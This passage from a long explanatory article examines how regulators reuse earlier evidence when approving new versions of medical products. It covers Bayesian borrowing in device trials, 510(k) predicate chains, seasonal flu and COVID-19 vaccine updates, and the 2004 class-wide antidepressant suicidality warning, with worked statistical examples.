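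The model gave the old data a fixed weight of 30%, so the 229 patients nominally counted as about 69. The main outcome was peak oxygen uptake during exercise, and the device would pass if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 0.975. Some patients died before the final measurement, so the result also depended on how the analysts filled in the missing values.

| Treatment of missing values | Probability of benefit, new trial alone | Probability of benefit with borrowing |
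|---|---|---|
| Deaths count as zero uptake (main analysis) | 0.960 | 0.989 |
| Deaths count as the lowest uptake observed | 0.957 | 0.988 |
| Last measurement carried forward | 0.911 | 0.977 |
| No values filled in | 0.916 | 0.978 |

In every row, the device passed only when the old data were included. Among patients who followed the trial protocol, it fell just short even with those data, at 0.974.

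In the main analysis, borrowing from the old data reduced the standard error from 0.455 to 0.364. By the FDA's formula for effective sample size, this added as much information as about 90 new patients, fewer than the trial enrolled. Under a normal approximation, borrowing this much from such a favourable result would raise the chance of a useless device passing from 2.5% to roughly 10%.

The choice of weight is harder to defend. Simulations had shown that a 30% weight would give about 80% power with 160 patients, which was a feasible number. A weight chosen this way depends on how large a trial the maker can run and has little to do with how similar the two generations are. The old data also came from the best-looking subgroup of a failed trial, and selecting a subgroup that way tends to exaggerate the benefit. With no missing values filled in, the estimated benefit was 1.08 ml of oxygen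 per kilogram per minute in the old subgroup and 0.48 in the new trial.

Impulse Dynamics also switched to a Bayesian analysis after the trial started. The first patients received treatment in 2014, and the company cut the planned enrolment from 230 to 160 after the FDA gave the device breakthrough status in July 2015. The FDA's guidance advises against switching methods midway, although the danger is smaller if nobody has seen the results.

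An advisory panel voted 11 to 2 that the device was effective and 12 to 1 that it was safe, and the FDA approved it in March 2019. But the agency did not accept the claim that it improved exercise tolerance, because oxygen uptake had barely changed in treated patients and most of the difference came from a decline in the control group. The approved use instead refers to walking distance, quality of life and functional status, which had improved significantly among patients in the new trial. Some panel members suspected a placebo effect, because the control patients had no implant. The old data enabled the device to pass its formal test, but the wording of the approved use rested mostly on the new trial.

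In the same approval, the FDA relied on similarity between devices to judge safety, without any calculation. The maker ran no new animal studies on the Optimizer Smart because more than 1,000 patients had already received some version of the device. Its two dog studies had used the Optimizer II. The US trials covered only about 327 implanted patients for six months, too few and too short to show late problems such as broken leads, the wires that connect the implant to the heart. The FDA considered the risks similar to those doctors already knew well from pacemakers and implanted defibrillators.

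### A stent with data to spare

Biotronik had less need of old data for Orsiro, its drug-releasing stent for heart arteries. Its new trial randomly assigned 1,334 patients to Orsiro or an established stent, Xience. The main analysis used a hierarchical model to add patients from two earlier trials that had made the same comparison. According to Biotronik's *Orsiro BIOFLOW-V Presentation* (2023), 948 of the earlier patients met the new trial's criteria.

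The outcome was failure of the treated artery segment within a year, which includes heart attacks, deaths from heart disease and repeat procedures. According to the FDA review in Innolitics' *ORSIRO Sirolimus Eluting Coronary Stent System*, the combined analysis estimated failure rates of 6.3% for Orsiro and 8.9% for Xience. The probability that Orsiro's rate was within the permitted margin of Xience's, or lower, was practically 100%. In the new trial alone, the rates were 6.2% and 9.6%, so borrowing made Orsiro's advantage look smaller. The FDA approved the stent in February 2019 without calling an advisory panel.

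However, all three trials had used stents with an earlier formulation of the coating. Biotronik tested the final formulation in the laboratory and in pigs, using 161 stents in one large animal study. The statistical model could account for differences between the trials, but there were no patient data comparing the old coating with the new one. The reviewers had to judge from the laboratory and animal tests that the difference was small.

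Biotronik could also cite sales of more than 1.5 million stents outside the US, with complaints about only 0.08% of them. However, about 6% of trial patients had a treatment failure within a year, which is a different measure from a complaint. A low complaint rate for a widely used older version is therefore poor evidence of how well patients did with it.

### A blood pressure device whose pilot did not save it

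Medtronic's Symplicity Spyral treats high blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidney arteries with radio waves. Its predecessor, the Symplicity Flex, looked very effective until researchers compared it with a sham procedure. The FDA reports that in an earlier trial of 106 patients, systolic pressure in the clinic fell by 32 mmHg with treatment and 1 mmHg without. In the sham-controlled trial of 535 patients, the device failed, lowering systolic pressure by only 2.4 mmHg more than the sham procedure.

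Medtronic suspected that the old catheter had destroyed too few nerves and that changes in patients' medication had obscured the result. It gave the new catheter a spiral of electrodes and ran two pilot studies of 80 patients each, one in patients taking blood pressure drugs and one in patients who had stopped. Two larger studies then enrolled 257 and 251 further patients, and their main analyses also used data borrowed from the pilots.

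The weight of the pilot data depended on how closely they matched the new results. FDA's *Bayesian power prior methodology for HTN-OFF and HTN-ON* describes the steps. Within the treated and sham groups separately, analysts compared pilot and new patients after adjusting for their starting blood pressure. The comparison produced a number p, near 0 if the results clearly differed and near 1 if they matched, which set the weight:

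a₀ = 1 − exp[−(p/0.5)³]

A p of 1 gives the pilot almost full weight, 0.5 gives it 63%, and 0.2 gives it only 6%. Because each group has its own weight, the analysis might use most of the pilot's sham patients and few of its treated ones. The borrowed groups would then no longer form a fair comparison, which would partly undo the protection of randomisation. The FDA considered the method novel and also asked for conventional analyses of all patients.

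The study without medication stopped enrolling after a positive interim analysis. The study with medication failed, although its pilot had suggested a benefit of about 7 mmHg. The trade magazine MPO gives its final probability of superiority as 51%, well below the 97.5% required for success. The FDA's advisory panel narrowly voted against the device, partly because of the failed study, according to Medtech Insight's *Medtronic Completes PMA Application For Symplicity Spyral Hypertension Device*. The FDA still approved it in November 2023.

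The prior left out the failed trial of the older catheter. This was reasonable if the redesign had fixed the cause of the failure, because the two versions would then not be exchangeable. But Medtronic's worldwide registry, which tracks long-term safety and effectiveness, includes patients treated with either version. Anyone using the registry as evidence for the redesigned Spyral has to separate the two versions, or explain why they are similar enough to pool in the registry analysis but too different to pool in the prior.

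### The same product in a new trial

Borrowing is simpler if the product has not changed, but the patients may still differ. Rebyota, which the FDA approved in November 2022, is made from donated stool and prevents repeated infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. Its maker, Ferring, used a hierarchical model to combine the final trial with a mid-stage one.

In the final trial alone, treatment succeeded in 71% of patients on Rebyota and 62% on placebo. A normal approximation gives a probability of benefit of about 0.92. Including the earlier trial changed the estimated success rates to 70.6% and 57.5% and raised the probability to 0.991, above the required 0.975.

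Almost all of the change came from the placebo group. Borrowing barely moved the estimate for Rebyota but lowered the placebo rate by about five percentage points, because placebo patients had done worse in the earlier trial. Pocock had found similar shifts between some consecutive trials of an unchanged treatment.

### The 510(k) route and the ASR hip

Most makers of medium-risk devices in the US never have to choose a discount. Under the 510(k) route, a maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the *predicate*. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests often suffice.

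The predicate may itself have reached the market through a 510(k), and so may its own predicate. Such chains can go back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress first gave the FDA broad powers to review devices. There may be no trial of the earliest device that meets modern standards. A new device can therefore be judged equivalent to its predicate even if nobody has shown that the predicate is safe.

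DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball moving in a metal cup, entered the US market this way without a clinical trial. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predecessors in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found a chain of 95 devices going back more than five decades, including metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. The ASR combined a large metal head with a shallow one-piece cup. In some patients the head pressed on the cup's edge, and the metal surfaces shed debris that damaged the surrounding tissue.

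DePuy recalled its ASR hip devices in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. DePuy cited data from the UK's joint registry showing that about 13% of patients with the ASR total hip had needed another operation within five years, as had 12% of those with a related ASR device that resurfaces the hip joint. The benchmark in England at the time was for no more than 10% of patients to need another operation within ten years. In 2011 the registry reported a failure rate of 29% after six years for the total hip.

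An assessor who borrowed evidence from older hips could have made the same mistake with a formal model. A low average failure rate among conventional hips would have given a reassuring prior, and a small, short trial would not have contradicted it, because many failures came years after surgery. But the engineering step of the FDA's similarity test would at least have required someone to ask whether the shallow cup and large head could change the failure rate. A prior built from earlier metal-on-metal hips would also have included their poor records.

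### Approval by supplement

High-risk devices such as defibrillators need full approval, normally with clinical evidence. After that, the maker can apply for changes through *supplements* to the original approval. Many supplements cover small changes, such as a new supplier or label, but some introduce a new model.

In 2004, the FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a lead that carries shocks from a defibrillator to the heart, as a supplement to an earlier approval, without a trial in patients. The Fidelis was thinner than its predecessor, the Sprint Quattro, which made it easier to implant but also, as doctors discovered, more likely to break. A broken lead can give a patient painful, unnecessary shocks or fail to deliver a needed one. Medtronic stopped selling the Fidelis in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000. In the company's data, 2.3% of Fidelis leads failed within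 30 months, compared with 0.9% of Quattro leads.

A trial before approval might not have prevented this. Detecting a difference between 0.9% and 2.3% with 80% power would require following about 1,250 patients in each group for two and a half years. The better safeguard would have been to limit early use while tracking enough leads to notice the difference. Similarity to the Quattro was a reason to expect a low failure rate, but the actual rate still needed monitoring.

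Evidence for a device approved by supplement can still include patient data. In October 2025 the FDA approved Edwards Lifesciences' Triformis, a replacement for the heart's tricuspid valve, through supplement 92. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) shows that the original approval, from 2017, was for an aortic valve. To support the new model, Edwards analysed records of patients whose surgeons had replaced the tricuspid valve with one of three earlier designs, according to Innolitics' *TRIFORMIS RESILIA Tricuspid Valve*. Because these designs had been used in the same part of the heart, reviewers could compare outcomes that mattered for the new use.

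### How small steps add up

A reviewer who compares each device only with the one before it can approve every step correctly and still lose track of the total change. Suppose each new version is allowed a failure rate up to 1.1 times the previous version's. After ten new versions, the rate could be 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), even though no single comparison would have shown an increase of more than 10%.

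Even without a tendency to get worse, the original evidence loses value along the chain. If θ₀ is the first version's failure rate and dᵢ is the change at step i on the log scale, then the rate after k steps is given by

log θₖ = log θ₀ + d₁ + … + dₖ

If the changes are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of δ, their total over k steps has a variance of kδ². If δ = 0.2, a typical step raises or lowers the rate by about a fifth. Knowing the first version's rate exactly is then as informative as observing about 25 events on the second version, but only 2.5 events on the version ten steps after the first. The later version's rate could plausibly be more than three times the original, or less than a third of it.

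The simple hierarchical model misses this because it treats all versions as equally related. If the first and tenth versions had equally precise data, it would give them equal influence on the estimate for the eleventh. A chain model gives more weight to recent versions and widens the prior with each step that lacks data. New patient data on the eighth version, for example, would leave only three uncertain steps to the eleventh.

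A reviewer can also limit the total change by comparing the new device not only with its immediate predecessor but also with the version on which the main evidence was collected, or with the best device now available. Rules that allow comparison with a reference product, including the EU's rule on reference AI models, need a fixed point like this to prevent gradual drift.

### Bad variants in a good brand

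The reverse problem arises when versions share a name and analysts count them together. In an invented example, one variant of a brand of artificial knee makes up 5% of sales and has a five-year failure rate of 9%, while the other variants have a rate of 3%. The brand's overall rate is 3.3%, which looks unremarkable even though patients with the bad variant face three times the usual risk.

The UK's joint registry found that some combinations of parts in the NexGen knee, a widely used brand with a good overall record, had unusually high rates of repeat surgery because the shin component came loose. The maker, Zimmer Biomet, recalled that component in December 2022. The problem was worst when surgeons had paired it with particular thigh components, so even an average for each separate part could have hidden some of the difference between combinations.

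Analysts can add a level to the hierarchical model that groups variants within brands, but shrinkage would still pull a rare variant's estimate towards the brand average. If the invented bad variant had 100 patients and 9 failures, and the brand average counted as 200 patients with a 3% failure rate, the estimate would be 5%. An analyst looking for dangerous variants should therefore report the unpooled 9% as well. Both estimates require hospitals to record the exact model of every part, because analysts cannot separate the variants later if the registry stores only the brand name.

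## Releasing an updated vaccine on its predecessor's evidence

Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so makers replace one or more strains in their vaccines nearly every year. Regulators in the US and Europe usually approve the new version without a trial in people. In effect, they count the old version's clinical evidence in full, without calculating a weight for it.

### How a strain change works

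Weir and Gruber (2016), in *An overview of the regulation of influenza vaccines in the United States*, describe the yearly cycle from inside the FDA:

1. Each February, experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) review the viruses in circulation and recommend strains for the next northern winter.
2. Within a few weeks, the FDA's outside advisers recommend strains for the US.
3. Laboratories supply matching viruses that grow well in hens' eggs. Each maker grows its own seed virus from these, and the FDA checks that it still resembles the recommended strain.
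4. Makers produce the strains one after another until late May. They usually start on at least one before the selection is final, at the risk of having to discard it.
5. Meanwhile the FDA prepares standard reagents for measuring how much of each strain's antigen, the viral protein that provokes immunity, a vaccine contains. Makers send in three to five batches of each strain so that both sides can compare measurements.
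6. Makers blend the strains, fill the vials and syringes, and send the FDA test results and samples from every lot.

Legally, the update is a supplement to the existing licence, and the FDA typically approves it by the end of July. The production process, the dose and the other ingredients stay the same, but the maker and the agency retest the identity and strength of each antigen. Killed-virus and purified-protein vaccines need no new clinical data. The live nasal vaccine needs a study of about 300 adults to confirm that the new strain is weak enough, which isn't a concern with a killed virus.

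The EU has similar rules. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Influenza Vaccines* (2016), a seasonal update requires neither animal nor clinical data. An update can also remove a strain. The agency's *EU recommendations for 2026/2027 seasonal flu vaccine composition* list three strains instead of the earlier four, because nobody has detected the B/Yamagata virus in circulation since March 2020.

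### Why Europe dropped its small annual trials

For decades, flu vaccine makers in the EU had to test each update on about 100 adults, half of them aged 60 or over, to measure antibodies and common side effects. The European Medicines Agency ended this requirement from the 2015–16 season. Its *Explanatory note on the withdrawal of the Note for guidance on harmonisation* (2014) explains that a year's mutations were unlikely to make much difference to how well a vaccine provokes immunity, and that trials this small could show little about safety. By the rule of three, if none of 100 people has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

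Wijnans and Voordouw (2015), in *A review of the changes to the licensing of influenza vaccines*, agreed that the trials could not detect changes in a vaccine's performance, but they had doubts about the replacement, which let makers follow at least 500 vaccinated people each season, 100 in each age group, and compare their side effects with those of earlier years. Wijnans and Voordouw thought so few people were unlikely to reveal rare, serious harms. They would have preferred to spend the money on linking vaccination registers to health records.

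Ten years of results proved them right. The European Medicines Agency ended the scheme in June 2025. Its *Explanatory note on the withdrawal of the Interim guidance* (2025) says the scheme was unsuited to finding rare events, had not helped to find faulty batches, and did not report in time to influence the next season's production. Often nobody knew how many people had received the vaccine, so nobody could assess changes in the rate of side effects. The agency now relies on routine monitoring, which it says proved able to find rare reactions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

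### The platform argument

Without new trials, regulators have to infer that the updated vaccine will behave like the old one. They argue that the same manufacturing process, or *platform*, yields a similar product, and that the vaccine works by a known mechanism. The vaccine provokes antibodies against haemagglutinin, the protein that attaches the virus to cells.

The FDA has relied on this argument most for bird flu vaccines. Makers can't test whether an H5N1 vaccine prevents illness while the virus barely spreads among people. The FDA's *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (H5) Virus Vaccines* (2024) explains that when the agency approved Sanofi's H5N1 vaccine in 2007, it inferred effectiveness from Fluzone, the company's seasonal vaccine, which is made by the same process. Trials supported a different dose for the H5N1 vaccine, with two injections of 90 micrograms instead of the standard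 seasonal vaccine's single injection of 15 micrograms per strain.

In the 2009 pandemic, by contrast, the FDA treated the new H1N1 virus as an ordinary strain change because H1N1 viruses had circulated in people before. Trials then confirmed that the usual dose was enough. The evidence required also depends on urgency. In 2024 the FDA proposed asking for human safety and antibody data when makers update H5 vaccines between pandemics, but in a pandemic it might accept those data after approval. According to *The Road to Readiness*, European regulators had already let Seqirus update an H5 vaccine on manufacturing data alone because they considered the platform well established.

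A vaccine on a new platform cannot take this route. Moderna had to run a large efficacy trial for mFlusiva, the first influenza vaccine to use mRNA, which instructs the body's cells to make the viral protein. *mFlusiva becomes the first mRNA influenza vaccine approved by the FDA* (Shroff, 2026) reports that it was 26.6% more effective than a standard-dose vaccine in adults aged 50 and over. The FDA still made approval for people aged 65 and over conditional on further data.

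A known manufacturing process can also reduce the amount of new safety data a vaccine needs. FDA's *Clinical Data Needed to Support the Licensure of Seasonal Inactivated Influenza Vaccines* (2007) recommends testing a new vaccine's safety on several thousand people. If the maker already sells a vaccine abroad that is made by the same process, the agency may accept a trial just large enough to rule out a serious reaction that occurs in 1 in 300 people. That takes about 1,150 participants if none of them has a serious reaction. The experience abroad therefore replaces perhaps a few thousand participants, though the FDA gives no formula for this.

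### Antibodies as a stand-in for protection

Counting infections takes a whole season, so regulators often use an immune marker instead. For influenza, a laboratory dilutes a person's blood serum step by step and records the highest dilution at which the antibodies stop the virus from clumping red blood cells. A result of 1:40 means the antibodies still work at a fortyfold dilution. For accelerated approval of a new vaccine, the FDA suggests, among other targets, that at least 70% of adults under 65 reach this level, measured at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

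The threshold comes from experiments decades ago in which researchers exposed healthy adults to weakened viruses. According to the FDA, half of people may be protected at a level somewhere from 1:15 to 1:65. In a study of children cited by Wijnans and Voordouw, the level was 1:110 for 50% protection and 1:330 for 80%. Results on this test have also varied up to 80-fold between laboratories. Wijnans and Voordouw thought that the official antibody criteria might have created a false sense of security, and according to the 2016 European guideline, no marker of protection has been confirmed.

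Repeating the antibody test for each annual update would also do little to predict how well the vaccine will match the season's viruses, which is the main thing that changes. A vaccine can provoke plenty of antibodies against its own strains while a different strain spreads through the population.

### Why effectiveness carries over less well than safety

Weir and Gruber put effectiveness at roughly 60% for a well-matched vaccine and much lower for a poorly matched one. Estimates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for the ten seasons from 2010–11 to 2019–20 ranged from 19% to 60%, with an average of about 42% and a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Some of that variation is sampling error. If all of it were real, someone who knew the earlier seasons' effectiveness exactly could still only predict that the next season's would fall between roughly 20%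 and 65%.

Flu vaccine effectiveness was modest again in the 2025–26 season. California Insider's *Influenza vaccine effectiveness lower in recent months* reports preliminary figures from US military health networks of 32% for children and 46% for adults. An H3N2 variant called subclade K caused most recent cases, and a CDC official named a mismatch with the vaccine as one possible reason effectiveness fell from the previous season.

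Serious reactions have mostly stayed rare through these changes. Most safety outcomes therefore vary little between versions, but effectiveness varies a lot, so an assessor can borrow much more from earlier versions when estimating safety than when estimating effectiveness. Regulators still need a new estimate of effectiveness each season. It usually comes from observational studies, which can be biased if vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in other ways.

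### The 2010 convulsions in Australia

In 2010 an ordinary update caused a new harm. The Australian maker CSL replaced all three strains in its vaccine Fluvax, and some young children who received the updated vaccine developed high fevers and convulsions. Febrile convulsions are usually brief and leave no lasting damage, but a few of the children became severely ill.

Western Australia was offering free influenza vaccination to all children under five, so many of the cases occurred there. In April, hospital doctors in Perth noticed an unusual number of convulsions in recently vaccinated children. The state suspended the programme on 22 April, and the next day the federal government advised against giving seasonal influenza vaccines to any child under five. Estimates ranged from about 4 to 9 convulsions per 1,000 doses of CSL's vaccine. Health authorities had expected fewer than 1.

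A trial on the old European model would have missed the problem because it included only adults. Even 100 young children would probably not have been enough, because at a rate of 5 convulsions per 1,000 children, there is a 61% chance that none of them would have had one. A 95% chance of seeing at least one convulsion would have required about 600 children.

Investigators at first found no cause. Other makers' vaccines contained the same strains without a comparable rise in convulsions, which suggested the cause was specific to CSL's product. Li‐Kim‐Moy and Booy (2015), in *The manufacturing process should remain the focus for severe febrile reactions*, discuss the explanation that CSL's researchers eventually proposed: the new H1N1 and B strains had left more complexes of viral RNA and lipid in the vaccine, which could trigger a strong fever response in young children. CSL's laboratory work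 suggested that a higher concentration of the chemical it used to break up the virus would remove more of the lipid. The company later changed the process, and in 2018 the FDA approved the vaccine's successor for children from six months old.

Regulators relied on the long record of CSL's process with earlier strains when they approved the update. But the process interacted with the new strains in a way it had not with the old ones. A platform's safety record is good evidence for an update only if the platform handles the new component as it handled the old one. Assessing an update therefore means asking how the changed and unchanged parts of the product work together, as well as whether the change looks small.

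The case also shows why approval without new trials has to come with monitoring. In the following season, US researchers watched for convulsions in 206,174 vaccinated young children. *Neurological Manifestations of Influenza Vaccination*, a review, reports that the risk was highest when children received the influenza vaccine together with a pneumococcal vaccine, at 5.9 times the usual rate.

Monitoring can also find much smaller risks than the Australian one. In a letter to the vaccine maker Seqirus, the FDA (2026) described an increase in febrile seizures among children under five in two consecutive seasons. Its analysts compared each child's risk on the day of vaccination and the next day with that child's risk one to nine weeks later, so stable differences between children could not distort the result.

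| Season and formula | Risk compared with later weeks | 95% confidence interval | Extra seizures per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24, four strains | 1.97 times | 1.09–3.54 | 21.2 |
| 2024–25, three strains | 2.94 times | 1.72–5.01 | 44.2 |

These estimates come from one of three insurance databases. At the higher of the two rates, a trial of 10,000 children would have, on average, fewer than 0.5 extra seizures. The data don't show that the newer formula is worse, because the two ratios differ by about one standard error. The FDA wanted the warning on every influenza vaccine approved for children under five. The Alliance for Aging Research (2026), a US advocacy group, objected that two seasons of data were too few to justify it.

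### The 2022 COVID-19 boosters

The first updated COVID-19 vaccines had no comparable history of strain changes. On 31 August 2022 the FDA authorised boosters from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna that combined the original vaccine with one against the Omicron variants BA.4 and BA.5. The companies had animal data on this combination but no human results. They also had antibody and safety data from several hundred adults who had received a similar booster against BA.1, an earlier Omicron variant. The original vaccines had a safety record from hundreds of millions of doses.

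The FDA had treated the influenza process as a possible model. But Pink Sheet's *COVID Vaccine Strain Changes Could Be Made By US FDA* reported that the agency had also said the first updated vaccines would need clinical trial data. The FDA then chose a composition that made such data very unlikely before the autumn campaign. Critics pointed out that some of the animal results shown to the FDA's advisers came from only eight mice. They also objected that the agency authorised the vaccines without reconvening the advisers, who had voted 19 to 2 in June to add an Omicron component but had not settled which one.

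The agency's main defence was that results from a full trial of the new version would have come too late. BA.5 was dominant that summer, but other variants had largely replaced it by January 2023. But the comparison with influenza was weaker than it sounded, because decades of strain changes had shown how much one influenza formula differs from the next, whereas no updated COVID-19 vaccine had yet been in general use.

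Later findings were mixed on whether the new booster was better than the original. Two small laboratory studies in late 2022 found that both raised antibodies against BA.5 by about the same amount. Larger company trials found a clearer advantage for the new one. Researchers estimated that in North Carolina the new booster was about 62% effective against hospitalisation or death, compared with about 25% for the original. But people had received the two boosters at different times and had chosen whether to get them, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The evidence from the original vaccine had given good reason to expect some protection from the new one, but much less reason to expect an improvement.

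In early 2023, US monitoring picked up a possible increase in strokes among older people after Pfizer's new booster. The signal came from one database, and others did not confirm it. Inflammation of the heart muscle, a known harm of the original vaccines, also remained a concern with later formulas. Pharmaphorum's *FDA tightens heart tox warnings on mRNA COVID vaccines* reports that the FDA's expanded warning uses data on the 2023–24 formula, with about 38 cases per million doses in males aged 16 to 25. Medical Design & Development's *FDA Requires Updated Warning About Rare Heart Risk with COVID Shots* reports that the CDC had previously found no increased risk in its databases going back to 2022.

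### Yearly formulas and the demand for new trials

COVID-19 vaccines have since moved to a yearly cycle. The US versions targeted XBB.1.5 in 2023–24, JN.1 or its descendant KP.2 in 2024–25, and JN.1 or LP.8.1 in 2025–26. In August 2026, the FDA approved XFG vaccines from Moderna, Pfizer-BioNTech and Novavax-Sanofi for the 2026–27 season. Reuters' *US FDA approves updated COVID vaccines for 2026-27 season* (2026) reports that eight of nine advisers had voted for XFG in May. European regulators still want evidence that an updated COVID-19 vaccine provokes a suitable immune response in people, but they don't require this for a seasonal influenza update.

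In May 2025 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccines centre, and Commissioner Marty Makary announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency would no longer accept antibody data as sufficient for everyone. Antibody results would still support approval for people aged 65 and over and for younger people at high risk. For healthy people under 65, the agency would expect placebo-controlled trials showing that vaccination prevents illness.

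Prasad and Makary argued that the benefit of another dose was uncertain for healthy people who had already had several vaccinations or infections. They noted that many European countries recommended boosters only for older and vulnerable people. Their argument holds even if each new formula works exactly like the last. The original 2020 trials mostly enrolled people with no immunity to the virus, but by 2025 almost everyone had some. The trial results might therefore not apply to people vaccinated in 2025, however similar the vaccines are.

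Opponents replied that the trials would take too long and that the policy would deprive healthy people of a vaccine they might want, for example to protect a vulnerable relative. The Alliance for Aging Research similarly argues that a large trial for each new influenza strain would finish after the strain had stopped mattering. It also cites WHO guidance against using a placebo where a safe and effective vaccine is already available.

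Delay is a strong argument against running a trial for every formula, but a weaker one against running an occasional trial. If yearly formulas are as similar as the platform argument assumes, a trial of one should also provide evidence about the next. However, the trial would cover only one season, and effectiveness varies between seasons. It would also have to be large to measure severe illness. If 1 in 1,000 unvaccinated participants went to hospital, a trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a vaccine halved the risk.

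The restriction was still in place in late August 2026. The new COVID-19 vaccines are for people aged 65 and over and younger people at high risk, according to Mid-Day's *US FDA approves new Covid-19 vaccines ahead of 2026-27 season* (2026).

The dispute also covers influenza vaccines. In an internal memo of November 2025, Prasad criticised the evidence behind their annual updates, including the antibody tests, and promised to revise the system. Twelve former FDA commissioners publicly opposed his plans for vaccine regulation, defending immune markers as a well-tested way to update vaccines quickly. The FDA then put new guidance on clinical data for seasonal influenza vaccines on its agenda for 2026. As of March, the FDA had not said whether the guidance would cover annual strain changes or only new vaccines, according to the Alliance for Aging Research.

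## Deciding whether a harm belongs to a whole class

The 2010 convulsions in Australia followed one maker's vaccine and not others with the same strains, so investigators could look for a fault in that product. Regulators often lack such a clear comparison. They find a harm in one product, have too little data on similar products to tell whether they share it, and must still decide which ones need a warning. A *class-level signal* is evidence of harm that regulators attribute to a whole group of similar products. In 2004 the FDA acted on one when it ordered that all antidepressants, including some with almost no data from children, carry a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young patients.

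### From paroxetine to nine drugs

In 2003, data from several trials of paroxetine in children raised concern that the drug might lead to suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts, according to Stone, Laughren and colleagues (2009), in *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults*. Paroxetine is one of the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which act on the brain's serotonin system. The FDA asked the makers of other antidepressants to search their paediatric trials for similar events. When the question first came up in 1991, the agency had looked only at fluoxetine (Prozac). Most of its advisers then found no clear evidence that the drug made adults suicidal, according to an FDA briefing (2006).

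Andrew Mosholder, an FDA epidemiologist, reviewed 22 of the paediatric trials and found that patients on antidepressants were nearly twice as likely to become suicidal as those on placebo. MDedge reports that officials cancelled his planned testimony to the agency's advisers in February 2004. The advisers still asked for stronger warnings as soon as possible, according to PsychiatryOnline's *FDA Poised to Intensify Suicide Warnings on SSRIs* (2004).

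Meanwhile the FDA had hired specialists at Columbia University to reclassify the events. None of the drug makers had designed their trials to measure suicidality, the agency's term for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and some records contained little more than "superficial scratch on wrist". The specialists read each case without knowing which treatment the patient had received. They excluded cases such as that of a child who had slapped herself, and put self-injury with no clear motive in a separate category. Counting those unclear cases as suicidal made little difference to the result.

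Tarek Hammad and colleagues at the FDA then pooled 24 trials of nine drugs, with 4,582 patients. Across all uses, the risk of suicidality was 1.95 times as high on a drug as on placebo (95% interval 1.28 to 2.98). For SSRIs in depression, the ratio was 1.66 (1.02 to 2.68). According to *Suicide in pediatrics*, about 4% of patients on a drug and 2% on placebo had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and none died by suicide.

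At those rates, an average trial of about 190 patients would produce roughly four cases on the drug and two on placebo, too few to expect a statistically significant result. Only the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study (TADS), a publicly funded trial of fluoxetine, had a significant result by itself.

In September 2004 the FDA's advisers voted 25 to 1, with one abstention, that the trials showed an increased risk (transcript in FDA, 2004). Matthew Rudorfer, the psychiatrist who voted no, thought that patients with side effects might have talked to doctors more often and so had more chances to mention suicidal thoughts. Judith O'Fallon, the statistician who abstained, did not see the clear signal that others saw.

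### Why the warning covered every antidepressant

The advisers found it harder to say which drugs the risk applied to. Laughren (2004), in *Overview for September 13 & 14, 2004 Meeting*, had told them that results differed between drugs, between types of drug and even between trials of the same drug. The FDA had tried several explanations and found none satisfactory. One manufacturer wanted the same label for every drug, while another wanted a separate label for each.

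The statistician Robert Gibbons argued that the data could not support statements about single drugs. Even after combining all the trials within a drug class, the FDA could reliably detect only about a fourfold increase in risk. A reassuring record for one drug might also mean little. Several advisers said they would have considered fluoxetine the likely exception before TADS, a fairly small trial that had recently changed their minds.

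They also worried about how doctors would read an exemption. The committee's chair, Wayne Goodman, said an exemption could steer prescribing towards a drug whose risk nobody knew. Another member expected sales representatives to present a lack of evidence as an advantage. Laughren was concerned that doctors might return to the older tricyclic antidepressants, which are more dangerous in overdose. Similarly, if a warning named only SSRIs, doctors might conclude that venlafaxine and mirtazapine, which are not SSRIs, were safer.

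The committee therefore defined the class by what doctors use the drugs for, not by their chemistry. It recommended that the warning cover all antidepressants in children, including those without paediatric trials, and all uses, including migraine and insomnia. On 15 October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

Some of this reasoning was about the drugs and some was about the effects of a label. Robert Nelson, a committee member, separated the two. He could find the data on a drug insufficient and still support a class warning. Daniel Pine, a child psychiatrist, preferred to say that no drug should be excluded from the warning, because he was less confident that the risk applied to all of them. This matters for anyone who cites the decision later, because a warning on an untested drug does not mean the committee found that the drug carries the risk.

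### What the evidence could say about one drug

A simple calculation supports Gibbons's point about weak data. Suppose a maker gives a drug to 250 young patients and placebo to another 250, and the drug raises the risk from 2% to 4%. The trial has only about a 26% chance of a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,140 patients in each group, or 2,280 in total, which is about half as many as all nine drugs had together.

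Comparing two drugs is even harder. If one doubled the risk, the other had no effect and each had a trial of 500 patients, a test would detect the difference about 13% of the time. Failing to find a difference is therefore very weak evidence that the drugs are alike. The committee was right not to clear any drug on these data, but the data were also too weak to show that all the drugs shared the risk.

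A hierarchical model can estimate how likely each drug is to share a harm seen in its class. The FDA's pooled risk ratio of 1.95 gives a class average of 0.67 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.22, and τ is the spread of the drugs' log risk ratios. The table compares a drug that has no paediatric data with an invented drug that has two cases of suicidality among 100 patients taking it and two among 100 on placebo, which gives a risk ratio of 1.

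| Spread between drugs (τ) | Estimated risk ratio | 95% interval | Probability that the drug raises the risk | Same probability for an untested drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.2–3.0 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.8–3.9 | 91% | 93% |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.3–5.6 | 68% | 74% |
| No pooling | 1.0 | 0.1–7.0 | 50% | – |

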